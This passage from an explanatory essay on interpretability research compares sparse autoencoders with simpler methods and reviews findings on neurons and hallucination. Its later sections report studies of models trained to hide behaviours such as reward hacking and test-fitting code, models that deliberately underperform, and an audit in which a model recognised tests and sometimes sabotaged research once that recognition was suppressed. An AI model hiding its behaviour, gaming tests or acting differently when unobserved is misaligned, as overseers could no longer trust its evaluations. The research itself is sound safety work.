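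The new reading has better support than the old one because it also predicts what the neuron should ignore. Hindustan Times reports that neither a dobermann's face nor a snail's shell activates it. But people can easily find something in common between any few pictures, and "a V shape" is vague enough to fit many objects. In a stricter test, researchers would fix the definition first, then ask people who cannot see the activations to sort new images by it.

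*Zoom In* also contained a circuit that appeared to show superposition directly, with a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons. The researchers had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata now says none of them do. This was the only such circuit in the article, and Cammarata has never seen another. The case resembles Casper's complaint, except that the example also misled the people who chose it.

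Researchers had evidence beyond the cat-and-car neuron that neurons were hard to read, so it would be too much to say that this one neuron sent the field in the wrong direction. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The cat-and-car neuron made the broader evidence memorable and suggested how to interpret it.

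### How many neurons have one meaning

Cammarata also claims more broadly that most neurons in language models are readable. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each side as a pole. The essay's estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, is that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job on each side, and those two jobs might be unrelated.

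Cammarata's recent findings look very different from earlier results. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, reports that short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model.

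The margin of error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. GPT-2 XL did not change between the two studies either, so the whole difference comes from better tools and a different standard. In 2023 an explanation had to predict how active the neuron would be, whereas the new figure counts neurons that have one main meaning. An earlier, looser standard had already given a much higher number. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a post about a 2022 paper, reports that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35 per cent of the neurons in ordinary models. Changing the models' design raised this to 60 per cent, possibly by hiding other features more deeply.

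Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of its examples still look mixed to him. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one thing, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

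In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using a newer Qwen model. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and a second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, a model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token from the description alone. Replacing the neuron with those predictions undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by removing it. Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest, and that some neurons are mixed.

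*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. Earlier studies had mostly looked at what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in an open Llama model raises the probability of "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The neuron seems mixed if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases.

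Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably compress many features into the residual stream but not into neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, a researcher could accept most of Cammarata's findings about neurons and still need other tools for the residual stream.

If this work holds up, the most familiar example of an unreadable neuron was in fact readable, which would support the premise about how the field chooses its examples. It would not show what causes failures, because knowing that a neuron detects V shapes, or cats and cars, does not explain why a chatbot invents a citation. A clear label also does not show how much a neuron contributes to a failure, and it may contribute nothing.

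### Whether convenient structures matter to failures

Most of the studies that Casper criticised explain something a model does correctly. They measure how well a circuit accounts for detecting curves or choosing a name, but not how many errors would disappear if the circuit were removed. The premise that convenient structures account for few of a model's failures is therefore mostly untested.

There is also evidence against this argument. The adversarial prompts for GPT-2 Small show that the mechanism behind a model's right answers can explain some of its wrong ones. Outlier activations are a stronger counterexample. They are conspicuous and easy to find, yet handling them carelessly ruins compressed models that people want to use. Convenient structures can therefore matter a great deal, so the criticism has to be weakened to the claim that convenience is a poor guide to which structures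 matter.

Researchers have also begun to apply the same tools to behaviour that users care about. Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model produced a fabricated answer and how it responded to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), as well as how it named the capital of Texas. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given flaws.

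Researchers who choose neurons as their unit of analysis still have to choose which behaviours to explain. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of SAE features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement. This result is useful for choosing a tool, but current chatbots hardly ever get subject–verb agreement wrong.

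testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, measures the new neuron findings against one of the field's founding papers, which hoped to explain unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour. Good results on typical text may not help much with that. Tigges and colleagues, for instance, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. For someone who wants to know how a model usually works, this is encouraging, because most of the activity can be set aside. But suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one reply out of 10,000. The mechanism could lie entirely within the activity that was switched off, and the average would barely move.

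Nanda makes a similar point about labels with a deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times. A neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Correct labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan. The same could be true of ordinary failures. When a model has no source to cite, it might fabricate one through familiar parts working together, such as one that recognises a request for a source and another that produces the format of a citation.

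### What carries over from toy settings

The main argument for toy models is that researchers choose the features themselves, so they can count how many a tool finds and how many it reports that aren't there. Nobody can do this for a large language model, because its true features aren't known. A tool that fails on a toy model is unlikely to be reliable on a larger model.

The small transformer that learned addition shows both the appeal and the limits. Neel Nanda and colleagues published the study in 2023. The network added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gave 7. Casper counted this among the tasks with obvious solutions, and the task does have one, but the network had found another. It treated each number as an angle, as if on a clock face with 113 positions, and combined the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

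*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers, and *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. For each possible answer *c*, the network in effect calculated cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only if *c* is correct. With one value of *w*, a wrong answer can score about 0.998, so the network added the results for several values of *w*, which made the correct answer stand out. Because the network was small, the researchers could check this account by examining its weights and running ablations.

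In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark later found a similar method for addition in three mid-sized, ordinary language models, which also represent numbers partly as angles. This is direct evidence against the premise that nothing carries over to such models. Still, a developer who wants to reduce arithmetic errors would do better to give the model a calculator.

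Other findings have carried over less well. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, describes how methods that had worked on an artificially simple model with 512 neurons gave disappointing results on real ones. In the simple model, researchers had found a feature that seemed to represent God. When researchers looked more closely at features like this in larger models, they found that the features might also activate on vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to the label.

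*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes the researchers who built the toy models of superposition, who thought the best way to validate the models was to check their predictions against observations of mixed neurons in real networks. If many of those neurons were not really mixed, as Cammarata argues, then part of the validation is lost. The toy models would still show correctly what a network can do when it has too few dimensions, but not how often real networks do it.

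Defenders of exploratory research also cite findings that other people put to use. They often cite the induction head, the second of two attention heads that together complete repeated sequences. Some researchers were trying to replace attention with a fixed-size memory that the model updates token by token, which takes less compute on long texts. Early designs predicted language worse than transformers did. In 2022 the team behind one design, H3, used the induction task to find out what was missing. Albert Gu and Tri Dao then used it to test their own design, Mamba, in 2023. A small Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved the task perfectly on sequences of about a million.

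This supports the defence, but not very strongly. Mamba's designers took a test of behaviour from the interpretability work. They could not have copied the circuit, because Mamba has no attention heads, and they needed to know only that a good language model should be able to continue a repeated sequence. Researchers had used similar memory tests before anyone described induction heads, but the interpretability work gave them a better reason to think this test mattered for language. The benefit was a more capable and efficient design, rather than a fix for a failure that users had complained about.

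Model editing is closer to what the critics want, since wrong and outdated facts are common complaints. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's neuron layers work as a memory, in which a neuron's incoming weights recognise a pattern (the key) and its outgoing weights add information (the value). Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to change single facts, for example so that a model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They first disrupted the model's processing of the subject, then restored one layer's activity at a time to see which layers brought the right answer back. This pointed to neuron layers in the middle of the network, and they edited one of those. A simplified version of their edit is:

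*W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)*

*W* is the layer's original table of outgoing weights, *k* is the activity that represents the Eiffel Tower, and *v* is the new output, which leads the model to say "Rome". The edited table produces exactly *v* when given *k*, and its output for activity at right angles to *k* is unchanged. The full method also accounts for typical activity in the layer, to disturb other facts as little as possible.

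The method did change facts, so an exploratory idea had led to a practical technique within about a year. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether the search for the right layer had helped. They edited facts at many layers and compared the results with what the search had shown. The search was almost no use for predicting which layer would be best to edit, and edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. The idea of a memory with keys and values had suggested what kind of edit to make, but locating the fact, the step most like finding the structure behind a failure, had contributed very little.

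## How interpretability tools compare with simpler methods on real problems

Hase and colleagues found the weak step in model editing by trying a simpler alternative. Similar comparisons can show whether other structures researchers study matter in practice. A developer whose chatbot misbehaves can already rewrite the prompt, fine-tune the model (train it further on suitable examples) or train a plain probe. Knowing about an internal structure helps that developer only if it leads to a better or cheaper solution than these methods do.

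### Why comparisons within the field are not enough

Researchers have mostly compared SAEs with other SAEs. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies measure things like how accurately an SAE rebuilds the original activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent a year largely on such work, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team found SAE designs with lower error, but could not say how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

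Newer sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs have not clearly helped with practical tasks either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes built from eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes from newer designs were slightly more accurate, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Agreement with published explanations is also a weak test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explain parts of circuits that human experts had already studied, and the agent looked competitive with the experts. But some of the experts' explanations were doubtful. They had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but it gave that token the most attention in only 42 per cent of 150 new texts. The model behind the agent also seemed to have memorised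 at least one published answer.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore looked for tasks they could describe without mentioning interpretability. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard, and its checklist for researchers includes outperforming prompting and fine-tuning.

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) beats simpler methods on a task, its features probably correspond to something real and useful. If it loses, the structure it is meant to find may be irrelevant to the task, the SAE may capture the right structure poorly, or the task may not require the model's internals at all. The winning method often helps distinguish these explanations. If a plain probe beats an SAE on the same activations, the information is there and the SAE has failed to isolate it. If a prompt or a word count does as well as any other method,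 the task didn't require examining the model's internals.

### Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In 2025 Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than a plain probe, which can use any pattern in the activations.

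The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts to the open model Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, such as role-play. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for a word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The plain probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

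To find out where information was being lost, Smith and colleagues trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations. Performance was almost unchanged on familiar kinds of prompt, but on unfamiliar ones AUROC fell by 0.048, to about 0.95, so the probe ranked roughly one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The SAE had lost some of the information in the original activations, which is good evidence that it was misrepresenting the model.

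Another possible explanation is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not supply a short list of the right features. Smith and colleagues suspect several causes. They also became less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a plain probe on unfamiliar data. If classifiers built from a few understandable concepts don't generalise better than plain probes, the result counts against that whole approach, not just SAEs.

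Earlier in the project, the SAE helped expose flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could score well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues corrected this and similar flaws before running the comparison. The plain probe might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns, so its excellent score is partly due to the SAE.

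### Probing on 113 datasets

Harmful intent may have been a poor task for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page and whether a text came from a person or a chatbot. They used normal conditions and four difficult ones: scarce training examples, training examples mostly of one class, some mislabelled training examples, and test data that differed from the training data.

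For each of 113 datasets, researchers trained five standard kinds of classifier on a model's activations, picked the one that did best on separate validation data, and recorded its test score. They then repeated the process with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes among the options. They chose the classifier before seeing the test results because trying many versions and reporting the best can make a method look better than it is. Under normal conditions, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. They brought no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced.

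Validation data is unreliable when labels are wrong or the test data differs from the training data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes directly with a plain probe under those two conditions. The plain probe did better on average in both.

One of the failures shows how an SAE label can mislead. A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was only 0.64, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Anyone relying on the label would have expected it to work in French too. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude Sonnet does work across languages, so not all SAE features have this limitation.

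The strength of the baseline also mattered. An earlier Anthropic study, which combined SAE activity from every token in the text, had found SAE probes slightly ahead on one biology-related dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they also combined tokens on 60 datasets, the share on which SAEs won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then gave the plain probe a better way to combine information from the whole text, and the SAEs' share fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

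These results mostly support the view that SAEs are poor at extracting information from activations, since the methods that beat them used activations from the same model. They are weak evidence that the tasks required access to the model's internals, because a program given only the text might do just as well on many of them.

SAEs did better at finding errors in the data. On a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature seemed to detect bad grammar, but its output often differed from the official labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25 per cent of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single feature was more accurate than a plain probe. This may be because the probe had learned from the faulty labels, while the SAE had learned its feature without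 them. The plain probe could also flag sentences with suspect labels, but the researchers noticed the problem through the SAE.

### Steering a model towards a concept

A tool that detects a concept may still be unable to control it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each layer studied. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so the SAE nominally had a feature for each one.

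In the steering test, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

*score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)*

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with a zero on any measure scores 0, so a method gets no credit for making the model write about baseball if the model stops answering the question. The table gives average results for the main methods.

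| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
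| Plain probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

On detection, a program that only counted words did almost as well as the best methods. This suggests that the task hardly required looking inside the model, although the test texts came from a language model and may have contained unusually obvious clues. Prompting was the best method for steering, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. This task didn't require looking inside the model either, because chatbots are trained to follow instructions and asking for a mention of baseball is an easy way to get one.

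The SAE also scored lower than other white-box methods. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, changes activations along a single direction, as SAE steering does, but it scored more than three times as high. The model evidently had directions that worked, and the SAE features with the matching labels were poor approximations of them.

The SAEs' weak results were partly due to poor feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose SAE features, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not. The plain probe was also excellent at detection but had almost no ability to steer.

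Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reversed the finding on SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network where users add tags such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active throughout posts with a given tag and mostly inactive elsewhere. They then removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though prompting was still better.

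This shows that some SAE features steer well and that poor labels had hidden them. But Jørgensen and Hansen started from a large pool and kept the best matches, so it doesn't show that a developer can usually find a good feature for a given concept. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven because they took its score from the earlier benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting improved on their new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have improved too. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

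### Removing knowledge and habits

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon, while keeping its other abilities. Interpretability should suit this task because it requires a precise change. In 2024 Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to remove bioweapons knowledge by holding the related SAE features at fixed values. Kantamneni and colleagues report that this was less effective than the baselines. Google DeepMind also lists unlearning among the tasks on which SAEs gave poor results.

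The features may have had little to do with the dangerous knowledge, or they may have captured only part of it, mixed with harmless biology that the model needs for other questions. Either would make it hard to remove the knowledge cleanly, and the loss does not show which explanation is right.

SAEs have had some success with narrower changes. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. With little labelled data, ablating SAE features worked better than the baselines. Smith and colleagues consider this a niche case, because regular expressions are a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite earlier work in which circuits of SAE features helped researchers find and remove bias in a classifier. Orgad and colleagues list SAE-based model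 editing among the uses of interpretability that researchers have tested and found to work.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

In all these tests the researchers knew what they wanted to detect or change, but auditors often don't. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it, and three succeeded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as reward hacking, which means seeking a high score in training by means the developers did not intend. Google DeepMind credits SAEs with helping to extract such a goal.

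The game showed that auditors can find a hidden objective, but four teams and one model are too few to measure what each tool contributed. Human auditors are also scarce and can't replay the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran it many times on 56 models. They had trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. Several of the behaviours resemble problems that people often complain about in AI, such as inventing citations, agreeing with users who are wrong, or presenting code that merely fits the tests as a complete solution.

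The agent could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. It was a black-box method in which a helper model wrote the beginnings of many varied texts for the target to continue.

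White-box tools helped less, and their value depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received milder training against confession. On models trained more strongly against confession, white-box tools on average made the agent do worse than it did with chat alone. A steering vector for honesty hurt the agent's results in every case, because it made models admit to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

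SAEs helped little overall, with one clear exception. In one of the models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the model about AI policy. Even here, the agent did better with two other tools, succeeding in 15 runs with a helper model that supplied openings for the target model's replies and in 14 with a white-box tool that describes activations in plain English.

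The agent sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant information from the SAE. For a model that wrote code to fit known test cases, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and never tested whether the model was fitting its code to the test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may make fuller use of such tools.

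Their results do not show that white-box methods are unnecessary for every audit. They cite a separate game in which black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also cite a method that compares activations before and after fine-tuning, which identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than prompting did. But deliberate fine-tuning on a narrow subject may leave unusually clear traces, and a fault that develops gradually in ordinary training could be harder to identify.

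### When a model recognises a test

The best-known recent practical success came from a 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. In some, it could delete incriminating files without leaving a record. The model took no harmful action in any of the 100 scenarios. But in more than 80 per cent of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use.

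The auditors tried to suppress this recognition with 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as talking with a user. The auditors turned each pair into a steering vector and subtracted it, which for this pair pushed the model away from "testing" and towards "conversation".

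All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. With some of them it also began to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios, though the rate for most vectors was between 0 and 5 per cent. When the auditors steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength, the model took no harmful actions, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The highest rate is uncertain because eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent, and because it comes from the most effective of many vectors.

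Suppression raised harmful actions from zero to a few per cent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Even in the scenarios with the largest effect, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests and partly because it had improved.

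The experiment doesn't establish Google DeepMind's stronger claim about the same audit, that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. As Anthropic points out, signs of a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The vectors might also have weakened the model's reasoning, or suppressed something related to ethics along with its recognition of tests.

Still, the structure mattered, because changing it altered behaviour and random changes of the same size did not. The auditors learned something that the original test scores had not shown. Google DeepMind notes that the most effective vector came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did not beat it. A simpler white-box method could therefore find the same kind of structure at least as well as SAEs.

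The obvious black-box alternative is to make test scenarios more realistic, which Anthropic recommends. Google DeepMind doubts that developers can keep making scenarios realistic enough to fool better models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

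### Discovery and known targets

Google DeepMind attributes this mixed record to SAEs being better at discovering unexpected things than at studying known ones. Someone who already knows what to look for can use examples to train a probe or make a steering vector. An SAE divides up all of a model's activity before anyone specifies which distinctions matter, so it may split the target across several features or miss it. The team made SAE research a lower priority partly for this reason.

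The losses fit this explanation well. For harmful intent, the 113 classification tasks and recognition of tests, researchers already knew what they were looking for, and simple methods that used examples or contrasting prompts did at least as well as SAEs. There is less evidence that SAEs are good for discovery. Researchers used them to find the punctuation problem in the harmful-request data, and Google DeepMind also credits them with the discovery that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. But AuditBench also tested discovery, and SAEs helped with only a few behaviours there, while black-box methods did best.

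Choosing a fair baseline for a discovery is also hard. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find another punctuation problem in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. When they later ran a plain probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, so it could have exposed the same flaw, but by then they knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues, who had a similar experience with question marks, are not sure they would ever have noticed the problem with only plain probes. A fair test would give one group of researchers an SAE and another group only simple tools, then count how many unknown flaws each group found in the same time.

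Developers already know how to recognize most everyday failures. They have plenty of examples of invented citations, for instance, and can use them to train a probe, fine-tune the model or test a new prompt. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more likely to be useful when users report odd behavior and nobody yet knows what the cases have in common.

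## What has been found inside models about everyday chatbot failures

Interpretability researchers have looked inside models for the causes of several common chatbot failures, which developers may not be able to work out from examples alone. They have studied invented facts in the most detail, and have also found structures connected with flattery, refusals and arithmetic. It is much harder to find a case where one of these discoveries changed a chatbot that people use.

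### How often chatbots get facts wrong

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models that could search the web. The two GPT-5 models date from August 2025.

| Model | Share of claims that were false | Replies with a major false claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
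| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Even the best of the four made a major false claim in about one in 20 replies. These figures presumably include errors that a model copied from a faulty web page, so the rate of invented claims is probably lower.

### Declining by default

A model trained only to predict text will guess when it lacks information. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the model continued with "Pickleball". In ordinary text such words are usually followed by the name of a sport, so naming one is a reasonable prediction even if the model has no information about Batkin. When the researchers asked the question as a user would, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a person. Fine-tuning had taught it not to guess when acting as an assistant.

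Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to competing groups of features. Their account has four steps:

1. The conversation format activates "can't answer" features. This seems to happen for any question, so the model starts out inclined to decline.
2. A name in the question activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, it also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the features from the first two steps.
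4. Other features, which have been promoting the name of a sport all along, now determine the reply, and the model answers "Basketball".

The circuit can misfire when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The model declined when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

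Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "can't answer" signal starts at 6, a familiar name subtracts from it, and the model declines to answer if at least 3 remains.

| Question | Familiarity signal | "Can't answer" signal left | Does the model have the fact? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | 0 | 6 | No | Declines |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 6 | 0 | Yes | Correct answer |
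| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | 4 | 2 | No | Invented answer |

This calculation doesn't check whether the model has the fact. Once Karpathy's name has suppressed the refusal, the model's best guess is a famous paper from his field.

Interventions supported most of this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same kind of features on the Karpathy question, the model eventually declined to answer. But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the Jordan question. They also had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

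Besides familiarity, the role a model is asked to play can affect the refusal signal. Anthropic reports that asking a model to play a child strengthens an "I don't know" feature, even for a question the model can normally answer.

### Steering a model's sense of what it knows

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in the smaller open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model got at least two facts about a name right, they classed the name as known. If it got every fact wrong, they classed the name as unknown, and they discarded the cases in between. They then scored each SAE feature by its activity on the last token of the name:

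*separation = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it*

A feature that activates on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. To find features for unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. To avoid features that worked only for, say, films, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories and chose those at the top. The resulting "known" feature activated on *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" feature on the made-up title "20 Angry Men". The "unknown" feature also activated more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

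Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. They used ten random features as a control. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger model.

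The "unknown" feature therefore works as a safeguard against invented answers. Its score for invention under the causal contribution formula would probably be negative, because removing the feature also removes refusals that prevent guesses. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals, not invented answers, so they did not measure the size of this effect.

Strengthening the safeguard is also a poor repair. When the "unknown" feature was turned up far enough, the model declined a question about a famous basketball player. The feature also reduced the attention paid to the name by later parts of the model, which normally retrieve the facts. Suppressing the "known" features causes a similar problem. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, it sometimes made the model answer the question about Jordan's sport with words such as "Hypothetical".

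Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs inside a model that an answer it gave would be wrong. In another Gemma chat model, one feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and it distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. That is better than chance, but a product that used this feature to warn users would raise many false alarms or miss many errors.

### Evidence for a method or insight into hallucination

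The Google DeepMind researchers who supervised this work think it mattered more as evidence that SAEs can discover unexpected things than as insight into hallucination. The project's researchers came across the features while using SAEs to study hallucination. They searched by comparing known names with unknown ones, without considering refusals, yet the features they found changed how often the model refused. The supervisors consider this important because there are many ways to build a vector that disrupts a model's "I don't know" replies, so success with a vector built for that purpose would have been weaker evidence.

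This judgement depends partly on the team's aims. The team wants to prepare for much more powerful AI, and expects methods to carry over to future systems better than facts about a small model. A developer of present-day chatbots might value the facts more. For example, they are a reason to test for invention using familiar people about whom the model has few facts, as well as complete unknowns. Anthropic's circuit study also found a similar mechanism in a commercial model, so the result is not unique to Gemma.

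Even so, Google DeepMind's assessment of what the evidence has achieved seems right. In the experiments with Gemma and Claude, researchers could get a model to decline to answer or to invent an answer on demand, but neither study produced a model that invented less overall and still answered the questions it could answer before.

### Neurons that predict false answers

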